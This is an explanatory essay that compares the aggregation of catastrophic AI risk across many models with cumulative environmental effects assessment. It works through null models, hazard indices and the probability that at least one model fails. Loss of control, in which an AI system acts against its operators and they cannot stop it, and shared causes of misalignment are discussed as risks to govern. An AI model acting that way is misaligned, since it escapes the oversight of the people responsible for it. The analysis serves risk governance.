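# Does catastrophic AI risk accumulate across models the way environmental stressors do?

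## Cumulative effects assessment and the comparison with AI

Cumulative effects assessment is the study of the combined effects of many human activities, past, present and planned, on one thing worth protecting, such as a river, a fish stock or a neighbourhood. It extends ordinary environmental impact assessment, in which an agency or company studies the consequences of one proposed project before going ahead. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to conduct such studies. Regulations issued in 1978 required an agency to consider the impact of its action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable future actions", whoever undertook them. According to the International Association for Impact Assessment, a professional body, impact studies in the US and Canada began to cover cumulative effects routinely during the 1980s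 and 1990s.

Officials decide on projects one at a time, but damage from many projects builds up in the same place. *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), a handbook from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that wrote the 1978 regulations, notes that the decisions of more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. It calls this "the tyranny of small decisions", a phrase borrowed from William Odum. Agencies often fell well short of the regulations. Of 89 short environmental assessments that agencies announced in the first half of 1992, only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions.

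Suppose ten factories stand on one river. Each has a permit to discharge 10 kilograms of phosphorus a day, and each discharges 8. An inspector who checks each factory separately finds that all ten comply with their permits. But the factories alone send the river 80 kilograms a day, and it can take only 60 before algae choke it.

Phosphorus is the stressor, a human-caused change that pushes a living system outside its normal range. The 8 kilograms from one factory are that factory's load, the amount of stress that one source places on the receptor. The receptor is whatever bears the effects, in this case the river. In a cumulative assessment, the analyst starts by asking how much stress the receptor can tolerate, then counts every load that reaches it, including loads from sources for which nobody has sought permission.

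US water law has a working version of this. As the Congressional Research Service (2014) explains, Congress expected that permits for industry and cities would often fail to clean up a river, because sources outside the permit system pollute it too. States must therefore list the waters that remain substandard despite the permits and set a "total maximum daily load" for each. The US Environmental Protection Agency gives the formula in its *Overview of Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*:

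TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

ΣWLA is the sum of the shares for sources with permits, ΣLA is the sum of the shares for everything else (farm runoff, natural background), and MOS is a margin of safety. On the invented river, reserving 6 of the 60 kilograms as margin and 14 for farms and background leaves 40 for the ten factories. If they split it evenly, each must halve its discharge, even though none has broken its permit.

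### How AI developers assess risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models mostly work like the inspector. The leading ones have published safety frameworks, which are rules that match model capabilities to required safeguards. Safeguards are measures that keep a capability from doing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, watching for abusive users, and protecting the model from theft. Before a company decides whether to start a large training run or release a model, it tests the model for dangerous capabilities. If the model crosses a set threshold, the matching safeguards have to be in place.

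The frameworks exist to manage catastrophic risk. Risk here means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, a definition that *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes from international standards. The threshold for "catastrophic" is a matter of convention. Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023 and since superseded, set it at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Discussion focuses mainly on two routes to such an outcome, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is the deliberate use of a model for harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop.

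Some developers publish a model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run such an open-weight model, alter it, or remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. This matters when comparing AI risk with river pollution, because a factory can at least stop its discharge.

Developers increasingly report marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to the danger relative to some baseline, such as a world in which the attacker has no AI model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, calls this a sensible approach in general, though much depends on which baseline a company picks. Marginal risk closely resembles the "incremental impact" in the 1978 regulations. The regulations told agencies to add that increment to everyone else's, but developers that report marginal risk ordinarily do not take this second step.

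Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that a family of models that each fall below the catastrophic threshold "might collectively exceed it". This could happen if adversaries combined several models that testers had each found safe, or if automation spread through many domains until its accumulated effect became dangerous, even though no single system was responsible. She was writing about the 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but the objection applies to any framework that assesses models one at a time.

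There is still a case for the developers' practice. Koessler and her colleagues think the risks could stem largely from a small number of high-stakes decisions at a few companies. If so, effort is best spent examining each decision closely, and a survey of every model in the world would mostly add noise.

### Earlier environmental comparisons

Several writers have reached for pollution or poison when they wanted to describe AI, and they wanted rather different things from it.

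In a discussion of medical AI, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said, "I think of machine learning kind of as asbestos" (Berkman Klein Center, 2019). He argued that machine learning turns up everywhere even though no one remembers installing it, and that if it has latent bad effects, people may discover them too late to remove it all.

Miranda Bogen developed the idea furthest, in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026). Forever chemicals, or PFAS, are synthetic compounds that were used in raincoats and food packaging and eventually ended up in human blood. Toxicologists at DuPont saw signs of harm in rats around 1961, but the company suppressed the evidence, and public science took decades to catch up. Bogen wants AI policy to learn from the regulators who dealt with such substances. She asks for serious investment in measurement by people outside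 the companies, and for attention to harms that build up at low doses, such as a ranking system that places certain job candidates a little lower every time. She also wants estimating a risk to be kept separate from deciding whether to accept it, as a 1983 US National Research Council report made standard for chemicals. She acknowledges that the analogy is limited, because the set of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a small change can affect how safe one is.

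Her most useful material on accumulation concerns radiation. Regulators have long assumed that any dose, however small, raises cancer risk in proportion. Under that assumption, a great many tiny exposures add up to a meaningful number of cancers. If doses below some threshold do nothing, the same exposures may cause none. Direct evidence at low doses is hard to get, so regulators largely have to pick one assumption as a default, and Bogen notes that such choices can change risk estimates by orders of magnitude.

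*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) compares AI risk to climate change. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Such a catastrophe is usually pictured as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", a view Kasirzadeh illustrates from the philosopher Toby Ord. Alongside it she presents an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller AI-driven disruptions (manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval) weaken society's resilience over time, until a trigger that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse. She likens this to the build-up of greenhouse gases from emissions that each seem minor, and wants governance to track accumulating risks as well as sudden events.

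The analogy between AI risk and environmental stressors is loose. Carbon dioxide emissions add up to a meaningful total. Kasirzadeh's disruptions also accumulate, but they can't be summed, because they amplify one another, spread between economic, political and military systems, and reach tipping points.

Concern about accumulating AI risk also appears without the environmental comparison. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, uses social media as its analogy and calls for safety assessments to cover harms from repeated use and from feedback between connected systems. It explicitly distinguishes these harms from sudden catastrophes.

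### The argument for importing the tools

None of these writers needs the arithmetic of the river. One can want better measurement, or worry about irreversible spread, without believing that the risks of separate models sum. Someone who wants to take over the environmental tools themselves, with a total and a cap, needs a more definite argument, which runs like this:

1. Many sources bear on one receptor.
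2. Their contributions can be put in a common unit.
3. Each contribution can be small enough to pass assessment alone.
4. The contributions combine roughly by addition.
5. So source-by-source assessment understates the total, and a cap on the total is the remedy.

Every step of the argument holds for the ten factories. For AI, premise 1 is the most likely to hold, since many developers' models reach the same population. However, the receptor may be a city in one scenario and public trust in documents in another, and loads on different receptors should not be added together.

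Premise 2 is sound in principle but weak in practice. Koessler and colleagues note that quite different risks can be expressed in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage. Other industries do something similar. The UK nuclear regulator, for example, treats a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. But Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk still highly unreliable, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Capabilities have no common unit that would allow them to be added together. Two models that each fall short of helping someone make a pathogen do not necessarily add up to one that can. And unlike a factory's outflow, the chance of an event that has never occurred cannot be measured directly.

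Premise 3 depends on how risk is spread among models. If most of it comes from a few of the most capable models, those models should fail when tested individually, and if they pass, the problem is with the tests or the threshold. GovAI describes one way the premise could still hold. Companies that judge themselves against one another might each accept a small increase in risk, and the increases might "accumulate over time" unnoticed.

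Premise 4 matters most, because the value of the other three depends on it. Suppose that each of ten models, assessed alone, raises the yearly chance of some catastrophic attack by 0.1 percentage points. (These figures are invented too.) If the risks add, the total is 1 point. If all ten models would give the same help to the same few people capable of using it, anyone who has one model gains nothing from the other nine, and the total stays at 0.1. If attackers can chain the models together to do a job that none can do alone, the total might be 3 points, or any other number, and the ten separate assessments would not reveal it. The same test results could therefore mean that the total is twice a regulator's cap of 0.5 points, below it, or six times it.

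The remedy in premise 5 changes as well. A cap works on the river because cutting a kilogram from any factory's discharge helps the river by about the same amount, so the regulator can divide the cuts in whatever way seems fair. If the ten models duplicate one another, making nine of them perfectly safe does not reduce the danger. If attackers chain the models together, source-by-source assessment does understate the total, as premise 5 claims, but so does adding up the separate figures.

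Environmental stressors and AI risk differ in what builds up. Phosphorus discharged into a river today adds to the phosphorus already there. Before a catastrophe happens, AI models mostly add probability, and two sources of the same possible event may overlap, in which case the total is less than the sum. Environmental assessors don't all treat cumulative effects as a simple sum either. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the US government's land, defined cumulative impacts in one assessment as "the sum" of all relevant actions, but the Council on Environmental Quality listed interactive effects, larger or smaller than the sum, alongside additive ones. The formulas for combining stressors differ accordingly. Bogen's remark about the radiation dispute, that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions", applies here too.

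For catastrophic AI risk there are at least six candidates for the accumulation rule, the rule by which the risks of single sources combine into a total:

- Additive rule: the total is the sum of what each model contributes.
- Independence rule: each model has its own separate chance of causing the catastrophe, and the chances of escaping it multiply.
- Maximum rule: the total equals the contribution of the single most dangerous model.
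- Spread: the risk grows with the number of people or groups who hold a dangerous capability, whichever model they got it from.
- Interaction: several AI systems together produce a harm that none of them would produce alone.
- Wear on a shared capacity: many systems each weaken something society relies on to absorb shocks, until a shock it would once have survived becomes a catastrophe.

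## How environmental stressors combine

The factories' phosphorus discharges into the invented river add up because masses add. But the combined effect of phosphorus, warmer water and a little pesticide on the river's insects is often larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Ecologists use a null model to predict the joint effect of two stressors from the effect of each alone, assuming that neither changes how the other works. They call the combination synergistic if the measured damage is worse than predicted and antagonistic if it is milder. Several null models are in use, and their predictions can differ widely.

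### Three null models

Pimentel, Albini and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors*, set out three null models that ecologists commonly use to predict the combined effect of stressors. In these models, C is the number of animals alive in an untreated tank, S_A and S_B are the numbers alive under stressor A alone and stressor B alone, and S_AB is the number alive under both.

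In an invented example, four tanks hold 100 animals each. All 100 survive in the untreated tank. Salt kills 40 in the second tank, leaving 60, and warming kills 30 in the third, leaving 70. The fourth tank gets both salt and warming.

Simple addition predicts

S_AB = S_A + S_B − C

which comes to 60 + 70 − 100 = 30 survivors. This is right if salt and warming kill different animals. The 40 that cannot stand salt would all have coped with the heat, and the 30 that cannot stand heat would all have coped with the salt, so no death counts twice. Statisticians would say that the two sensitivities are negatively correlated. This is the additive rule.

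Multiplication predicts

S_AB = S_A × S_B / C

or 60 × 70 / 100 = 42 survivors. Here an animal's tolerance of salt says nothing about its tolerance of heat. Warming kills 30% of any group it reaches, including 30% of the 40 animals that salt would have killed anyway. Those 12 animals are double hits, and since they can only die once, the toll is 58 rather than 70. This is the independence rule.

Dominance predicts

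S_AB = min(S_A, S_B)

or 60 survivors. The same frail animals succumb to both stressors, so all 30 that warming would kill are already among the 40 that salt kills, and warming adds nothing. This is the maximum rule. (Pimentel and colleagues write min(C, S_AB) on the left-hand side, which also covers changes that help some species. When both stressors do harm, their version reduces to the one here.)

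The multiplication and dominance formulas only work on survivor counts. With death counts, the multiplication formula divides by zero because the untreated tank had no deaths, and the dominance formula, which takes the lower count, picks the milder stressor instead of the worse one.

The three predictions for salt and warming together are 30, 42 and 60 survivors, and all three are consistent with the same results from the single-stressor tanks. Even careful tests of salt alone and warming alone therefore can't determine which prediction is right. Researchers have to find out whether the same animals are vulnerable to both stressors, or expose a tank of animals to both.

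How much this matters depends on how many stressors there are and how strong they are. The table gives predicted losses per 100.

| Loss from each stressor alone | Simple addition | Multiplication | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 30 | 70 | 58 | 40 |
| 70 and 60 | 130 | 88 | 70 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1.99 | 1 |
| Ten stressors, 1 each | 10 | 9.6 | 1 |

The example with losses of 70% and 60% comes from *Rethinking our approach to multiple stressor studies in marine environments* (Griffen, Belgrad and colleagues, 2016), which uses it to show that adding effects together fails when they are large, since a population cannot lose 130% of its biomass.

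For weak stressors, the choice between addition and multiplication hardly matters, because so few individuals would be killed by more than one. If two stressors each kill one individual in 100, dominance predicts one death per 100 and the other two models predict about two, a difference that would be hard to detect in a tank experiment. With ten such stressors, the gap is about tenfold. So when many small sources affect one receptor, whether they harm the same individuals matters more than whether to add or multiply their effects.

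### What experiments and field data show

The standard experiment compares four groups: a control, each stressor alone, and both together. Crain, Kroeker and Halpern (2008), in *Interactive and cumulative effects of multiple human stressors in marine systems*, collected 171 such experiments on marine and coastal life. Compared with the sum of the separate effects, the combined effect was additive in 26% of them, greater (synergistic) in 36% and smaller (antagonistic) in 38%. Where experimenters had added a third stressor, the interaction changed significantly in two-thirds of cases, and the number of synergistic results doubled. How salt and warming combine is therefore a poor guide to how they combine when a pesticide is added. Most of these experiments took place in laboratories, whereas the sea nearly always has more than two stressors.

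These percentages are less solid than they look, for two reasons.

The share of interactions counted as synergistic depends on how synergy is defined. Piggott, Townsend and Matthaei (2015), in *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors*, reclassified Crain and colleagues' data and got 43% antagonistic, 31% synergistic and 26% additive. The disputed cases were mostly pairs in which one stressor helps and the other harms. For example, if one stressor has an effect of +1 and the other −1, addition predicts 0. Crain and colleagues counted a joint effect of −0.5 as synergy because it is worse than 0, while Piggott and colleagues counted it as antagonism because it is milder than the effect of the harmful stressor alone.

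The other reason is statistical. Researchers often take logarithms of their data before analysis, to meet the assumptions of the usual test. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a test for addition on logged data is a test for multiplication. Griffen and colleagues reviewed 143 published marine studies, including the ones behind the 2008 synthesis, and found that about a third had done this and then discussed the results as if they had tested addition. The 26% labelled "additive" therefore probably includes both additive and multiplicative effects.

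The word "synergistic" means little until one knows the null model. Suppose that 36 animals survive in the tank with both salt and warming. The multiplicative model predicted 42 survivors, so the combination is synergistic relative to that model, because fewer animals survived than predicted. The additive model predicted 30, so the same result is antagonistic relative to that one, because more survived than predicted.

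Some interactions between stressors are real. More silt settles in slow water, so a stream that loses flow also accumulates more sediment. Detoxifying a pollutant uses energy that an animal then lacks for coping with heat. Pimentel and colleagues re-analysed a four-day toxicity test on 620 freshwater amphipods, small shrimp-like crustaceans, exposed to the insecticide imidacloprid and the fungicide tebuconazole in various proportions. The mixture killed more of them than a multiplicative null model predicted, and the excess was consistent at low and intermediate doses of imidacloprid. They chose that model because the two chemicals work in different ways and they assumed that sensitivity to one is unrelated to sensitivity to the other.

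Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, compared 121 experiments on survival with five null models instead of choosing one. The experiments came from two earlier syntheses, one of them Crain's. Only 29% of the results fell within 5 percentage points of simple addition. About 54% fell within the range spanned by the five models, while 24% were deadlier than every model predicted and 22% were milder than every model predicted.

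Simple addition underestimated deaths by 8 points on average, and multiplication and dominance underestimated them by more. Addition always predicts at least as much harm as the other two, but the measured harm was often greater still, so addition is not reliably cautious. Errors on single experiments were also large, with a standard deviation of around 32 points for all three methods.

Under the stressor addition model, one of the five, combined deaths can far exceed the sum of the separate deaths even when the stressors don't interfere with each other. The model assumes that every animal has one fixed capacity for stress of any kind and dies when its total stress exceeds that capacity. Most animals have a middling capacity, so a load that kills only the weakest leaves many of the others close to their limit, and a modest second load can kill them. In one of Dey and Koops's worked cases,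 stressors that kill 30% and 11% separately kill 78% together under this model, compared with 41% under simple addition and 30% under dominance.

In Dey and Koops's simulations no model always predicted the most deaths, so no single model was the cautious choice in every case. They recommend calculating the joint effect under several plausible models and reporting the range, even though it will often be wide. Pimentel and colleagues want researchers to choose one null model beforehand, based on what they know about how the stressors work. Dey and Koops doubt that such knowledge yet predicts anything. The scatter in the 121 experiments supports Dey and Koops, at least for predicting effects that nobody has measured. One of Pimentel's own cases shows the difficulty. The team tested addition because they expected salt, which damages tissue, and slow water, which deprives mayfly nymphs of oxygen,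 to kill different nymphs. But different mechanisms would more naturally make the two sensitivities unrelated, which calls for multiplication. The data did not contradict addition, though a test on 64 small artificial streams could easily miss a modest departure from it.

Outside the laboratory, the most common finding is simpler. *Impacts of multiple stressors on freshwater biota across spatial scales and ecosystems* (Birk, Chapman and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 European cases, each pairing two stressors with one biological response, such as the amount of algae or the variety of insects. The data came from experiments in artificial ponds and channels, from 14 river basins, and from surveys spanning many basins. The researchers fitted a regression to each case to see which terms were statistically significant.

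Only one of the two stressors had a significant effect in 39% of cases. In 28% both did and their effects were additive, and in 33% the two interacted. Only one stressor had a significant effect in 62% of lake cases, compared with 28% of river cases. In lakes that stressor was usually nutrient enrichment, like the phosphorus in the invented river, which supports the traditional policy of cutting nutrients first there. Results for rivers were more mixed, and Birk and colleagues think river managers have to tackle several stressors at once.

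Two things limit what these results show. A second stressor can fail to reach significance just because the data are noisy, and the median regression explained only 19% of the variation in the response. Birk and colleagues also transformed their continuous data before fitting the regressions, so by Griffen's argument "additive" here does not strictly mean additive on the original scale.

The 39% also shouldn't count as support for the maximum rule, because the other stressor may just have been weak in many of the lakes. Under the maximum rule, both stressors are dangerous and kill the same animals, so the weaker one is redundant. If warming alone kills no animals, then addition, multiplication and dominance all predict the toll from nutrients alone. A single source can therefore determine the total either because the sources overlap or because they are very unequal. Fixing the worst source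 removes most of the harm if the sources are unequal, but if they overlap, the next one kills the same victims anyway.

### The hazard index and the Maximum Cumulative Ratio

Regulators of toxic chemicals worry about a kind of accumulation that none of the three null models can produce. Suppose two doses are each too small to harm anyone. Addition, multiplication and dominance all predict no joint harm, because each model calculates joint harm from the separate effects, which are both zero. But if the two chemicals act on the body in the same way, the second dose acts like more of the first, and together they may cross a threshold that neither reaches alone.

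The remedy is to add doses instead of effects, after scaling each by its potency. Toxicologists call this concentration addition or dose addition. In the simplest version, each chemical gets a hazard quotient:

HQ = dose received / permitted dose

A quotient of 0.5 means half the dose that regulators consider acceptable. The hazard index is the sum of the quotients:

HI = HQ₁ + HQ₂ + … + HQₙ

An index above 1 is a warning even if every quotient is below 1, just as ten factories can together pollute too much while each complies with its permit.

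Adding up the quotients takes work, since someone has to measure every chemical and find a permitted dose for each. Price and Han (2011), in *Maximum Cumulative Ratio (MCR) as a Tool for Assessing the Value*, proposed a way to tell when the effort changes the answer. The Maximum Cumulative Ratio divides the index by the largest single quotient:

MCR = HI / (largest HQ)

The maximum cumulative ratio (MCR) is a mixture's total hazard divided by the largest hazard from any single chemical in it. With n chemicals, it ranges from 1, when one chemical accounts for all the hazard, to n, when all contribute equally. The share of the hazard that a chemical-by-chemical assessment misses is 1 − 1/MCR.

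Price and Han illustrate this with two people, each exposed to five chemicals.

| | Hazard quotients | Index | Ratio | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 | 3 | 3.8 | 73% |
| Person 2 | 2.7, 0.29, 0.008, 0.001, 0.001 | 3 | 1.1 | 10% |

Person 1 and Person 2 both have three times the acceptable combined exposure. An inspector who checks one chemical at a time would catch Person 2's problem, because one chemical alone is at 2.7 times its acceptable level. Finding Person 1's problem takes a cumulative assessment, because each of the five exposures is acceptable on its own.

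To see which kind of person is more common, Price and Han used 3,099 US Geological Survey samples of surface water, collected between 1992 and 2001, that each contained at least five detectable pesticides or breakdown products. They assumed that a 60-kilogram adult drinks two litres of the water every day. The index exceeded 1 in only 63 to 66 samples, about 2%, depending on how they treated chemicals too scarce to detect. In those samples the ratio averaged about 1.3, and it never went much above 3. On average, a chemical-by-chemical assessment would have missed 20 to 25% of the hazard. People drinking the most hazardous water would mostly have resembled Person 2.

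Some of this follows from arithmetic. The index ranged from 0.00001 to 57 across the samples. When quantities vary that much, a very large total nearly always contains one very large part, so the worst mixtures will tend to have low ratios whatever the chemicals are. The same should hold for any sources whose sizes differ by orders of magnitude, but not for sources of similar size, such as the ten equal factories on the invented river, which have a ratio of 10.

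Price and Han worked for the Dow Chemical Company, and a chemical manufacturer stands to benefit from a finding that chemical-by-chemical regulation misses little. However, their assumptions tend to overstate exposure, since many of the samples came from streams that nobody would use for drinking water and the calculation ignored water treatment. A more serious limitation is that the survey covered only 83 pesticides and breakdown products. People also take in other chemicals from food, air and water, and leaving out small contributors tends to make the ratio look lower than it is.

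A follow-up by Han and Price (2011), *Determining the Maximum Cumulative Ratios for Mixtures Observed in Ground Water Wells*, partly supports this. It applied the method to 618 samples from wells that supply public water systems, this time including metals and industrial solvents. The index exceeded 1 in 26 to 34% of samples, and in those the ratio averaged 1.7 to 2.1. A ratio of about 2 means that a chemical-by-chemical assessment misses about half the hazard, much more than in the river study. In the most hazardous 2% of samples, the ratio fell back to about 1.2. Arsenic was the largest contributor to the index overall. The same two Dow researchers did both studies, so the second is not an independent check, but it does show that the answer depends on which chemicals are counted.

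The ratio also indicates when the debate over null models can be set aside. Price and Han cite earlier work on pesticide mixtures, which found that dose addition and the independence rule give virtually identical predictions when the ratio is close to 1. If one source is much larger than the others, the method used to add in the others makes little difference, as long as they don't interact with it.

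### What addition is good for

Regulators use the hazard index to screen mixtures, not to measure harm. In the first tier of the World Health Organization's scheme, which Price and Han followed, assessors add up the hazards of all the chemicals. If the index is below 1, they stop. If it is above 1, they move on to further tiers, where they use more realistic exposures and consider how each chemical works. In the first tier, assessors knowingly add effects that may not belong together, such as one chemical's damage to the liver and another's to the nerves, because overstating the hazard is safer than understating it.

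In the later tiers, assessors have to justify using addition. *Guidance Document on Scientific criteria for grouping chemicals into assessment groups* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2021), written for the European Food Safety Authority, tells assessors to group chemicals before summing them. The best ground for grouping is a shared mechanism. Organophosphate insecticides belong together because they all disable the same enzyme in the nervous system, and dioxins because they all bind to the same receptor in cells. If the mechanism is unknown, assessors may group chemicals by a shared adverse effect, though with more uncertainty.

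To keep the groups manageable, the guidance lets assessors leave out chemicals that contribute little, and suggests 10% of the combined risk as a starting cut-off. Applied literally, that would drop every chemical in a group of twenty equal contributors, because each contributes only 5%. The cut-off therefore suits a mixture like Person 2's but fails badly for one like the river's.

Addition is therefore a reasonable default when the sources act in the same way on the same receptor and the doses are low. It suits the factories' phosphorus because that is all one substance. In other cases, addition overstates the total when sources reach the same victims, and it can even predict more deaths than there are animals. It understates the total when stressors amplify one another or draw on the same limited capacity, so a mixture can pass the screen and still do harm.

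Premise 4 of the argument for importing the tools, that contributions combine roughly by addition, is thus unreliable even for the rivers and lakes it came from. A comparison between AI risk and environmental stress has to specify which rule for combining stressors it uses, because the three null models give very different totals. These null models apply to failures of AI models as readily as to deaths in a tank. Choosing among them requires knowing how far the sources' victims overlap and how unequal the sources are, which a test of one source in isolation does not reveal.

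## The probability that at least one of many models fails

Some catastrophes need only one model. If one company's system escapes its operators and does irreversible harm, the good behaviour of every other model is no help. Loss of control is the main case, and it turns accumulation into a question about probability: given each model's chance of failing, how likely is it that at least one fails? (Harms that need several systems acting together work differently.)

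In an invented example, the coming year could go in 100,000 equally likely ways. Five companies each run one model, and each model causes a catastrophe in 1,000 of these futures, a 1% chance. The total risk is the share of futures in which at least one model causes a catastrophe, so it depends on whether the models fail in the same futures or in different ones.

The total cannot be below 1%, because model A's 1,000 futures count whatever the other models do. It equals 1% if all five models fail in exactly the same futures. It cannot be above 5% either, because five sets of 1,000 futures cover at most 5,000, and they cover that many only if no two models ever fail in the same one. Writing p₁ to pₙ for the chances that models 1 to n fail:

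largest of p₁ … pₙ ≤ P(at least one fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Between these limits lies the case of independence, where one model's failure reveals nothing about another's. The chances of avoiding each failure then multiply:

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

For the five models this gives 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

These are the ecologists' three null models, applied to possible futures instead of animals. A future without a catastrophe corresponds to a surviving animal, and a world without the AI models corresponds to the untreated tank.

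| Null model | Futures in which the models fail | Chance of no catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | All different | 1 − (p₁ + … + pₙ) | 5% |
| Multiplication | Unrelated | (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ) | 4.9% |
| Dominance | The same | Smallest of the (1 − p) | 1% |

In the tank experiments, deaths often exceeded the sum of the stressors' separate effects. By contrast, the chance that at least one model fails can never exceed the sum of the models' separate chances of failing. But this limit holds only if each chance is the model's chance of failing in the real world, where it has competitors. If assessors study a model as though it had no competitors, and competition makes its developer hurry, the chance they add to the sum will be too low.

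As with weak stressors, overlap matters much more than the choice between addition and independence. For two equally risky models:

P(at least one fails) = p × (2 − c)

Here c is the chance that the second model fails if the first does. If each model's chance of failing, p, is 1%, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99% when the failures are independent (c = 1%), 1.5% when c is 50%, and 1% when c is 100%. Two models could fail together four times as often as chance predicts and c would still be only 4%, for a total of 1.96%. Evidence that models fail together "more often than chance" is therefore little reason not to add their risks, because the sum is far too high only when c is large.

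### A common cause

The most plausible source of that much overlap is a common cause, one underlying fault that can make several models fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that all five companies use the same training method, and there is a 2% chance that it produces models that turn against their operators. If it does, each model has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, because companies differ in how closely they watch their models and how lucky they are. If the method is sound, no model fails. Each model on its own still has a 1% chance of failing, but the total is

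0.02 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 1.94%

The first model adds 1 percentage point, the second half a point, the third a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds 2% however many models there are. An inspector who correctly found a 1% risk in every model could not tell this case from the independent one, where the total for five models is 4.9%.

A common cause also means that an accident at one company changes the estimated risk of the other companies' models. If failures were independent, each of those models would still have a 1% chance of failing. Here the accident shows that the method is unsafe, so their chance of failing rises to 50%. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) applies similar reasoning when it recommends that, if any company's frontier model shows egregious misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend, other developers should explain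 why they do not expect the same in their own models. The theoretical reasons for misalignment, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour, are not specific to one company's methods.

Shared causes of failure lower the chance that at least one of several models fails, but they raise the chance that all of one model's safeguards fail together, so sharing a method isn't necessarily safer. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, with a catastrophe only if all ten fail. The risk is one in ten billion if the failures are independent and 10% if they are perfectly correlated. In a theoretical analysis, they also compare seven alignment techniques (methods for making a model act as its makers intend) against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques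 are vulnerable to the same conditions.

In their example, five models with independent safeguards would carry a total risk of about five in ten billion. If one flaw could defeat every safeguard in every model, the total would be 10%. Overlap between safeguards thus raises the total by a factor of hundreds of millions, which far outweighs the reduction from overlap between models, a factor of five at most.

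The expected number of failures is always the sum of each model's chance of failing, even if the failures share a common cause. For five models with a 1% chance each, it is 0.05. If each failure does separate damage, as when a model gives a user bad medical advice, expected harm adds up in the same way. A catastrophe that can happen only once is different, because four models failing is no worse than one failing.

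### Models of unequal risk

The examples so far have given every model the same chance of failure. Suppose instead that the chances are 4%, 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.2% (also invented). They still add up to 5%, but the largest is now 4%, so the probability that at least one model fails must lie between 4% and 5%. If the failures are independent, it is 4.96%.

The Maximum Cumulative Ratio, the sum of the risks divided by the largest one, is 1.25 for these models and 5 for five equally risky ones. The probability that at least one model fails lies between the largest individual probability and their sum, so the ratio is the largest factor by which not knowing how the failures overlap can change the answer. At 1.25, the assessor can set aside the question of common causes and work on the riskiest model, since making the other four perfectly safe would lower the probability by at most 1 percentage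 point. At 5, the main thing to find out is how much the failures overlap.

Companies with similar models and safeguards would be close to the equal case. One company that was well ahead of the rest, or much more careless, would bring the ratio close to 1.

### Does a second model double the risk?

GovAI considers two equally risky models in its critique of companies that would relax their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Its brief argues that if one model carries a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, two such models "could double that probability". The combined probability is exactly 2% if the two models never both fail, and 1.99% if their failures are independent. "Could" is the right word, since 2% is the upper limit. But GovAI does not argue that the failures are separate, and with the common cause described above, the second model adds only half as much risk as the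 first.

Which figure is closer depends on what makes up the 1%. Loose permissions, poor security or a monitoring system that someone forgot to switch on are specific to one company, so a second company's mistakes would mostly add to the total risk. A flaw in how everyone trains models is a risk both companies share, so the second company would add little.

GovAI's objection holds either way. The companies in question say they would relax safeguards only where this would not meaningfully increase total risk. For loss of control, that requires the competitor's model to fail in nearly every future where theirs would.

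### When one failure is already enough

Another reason the increments shrink at high probabilities is that several models may each be enough to cause the same outcome. Philosophers and lawyers call such an outcome overdetermined.

In an online debate about marginal risk in April 2026, a critic of the concept argued that with only three to ten developers at the frontier, one developer's marginal risk should "naively" be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which is hardly enough to make an unacceptable risk acceptable. A commenter replied with a thought experiment in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system able to kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of having aligned it by then. If the first such system is aligned, it prevents the other developers from releasing a dangerous one, and if not, everyone dies.

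The chance that at least one of the three developers succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first system built is misaligned 90% of the time, so the chance of doom is 89.28%. With two developers it is 86.4%, and with one it is 72%. The third developer adds 2.88 points, far less than a third of the total, although it is just as reckless as the other two.

The critic conceded that the calculation had been too simple, and added that dividing the total by the number of developers works better when the risk is smaller. Whether it works better depends on why the risk is small, as changing the two inputs to the commenter's formula one at a time shows.

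| Chance that each developer builds it | Chance that it is misaligned | One developer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 72% | 86.4% | 89.3% |
| 80% | 1% | 0.80% | 0.96% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.90% | 1.79% | 2.67% |

In the bottom row, the risk is small because the technology may never arrive, and each additional developer adds nearly as much risk as the one before. In the middle row, the risk is small because alignment usually works. The third developer there adds almost nothing, because someone else would have built the system anyway and only the first system built affects the risk.

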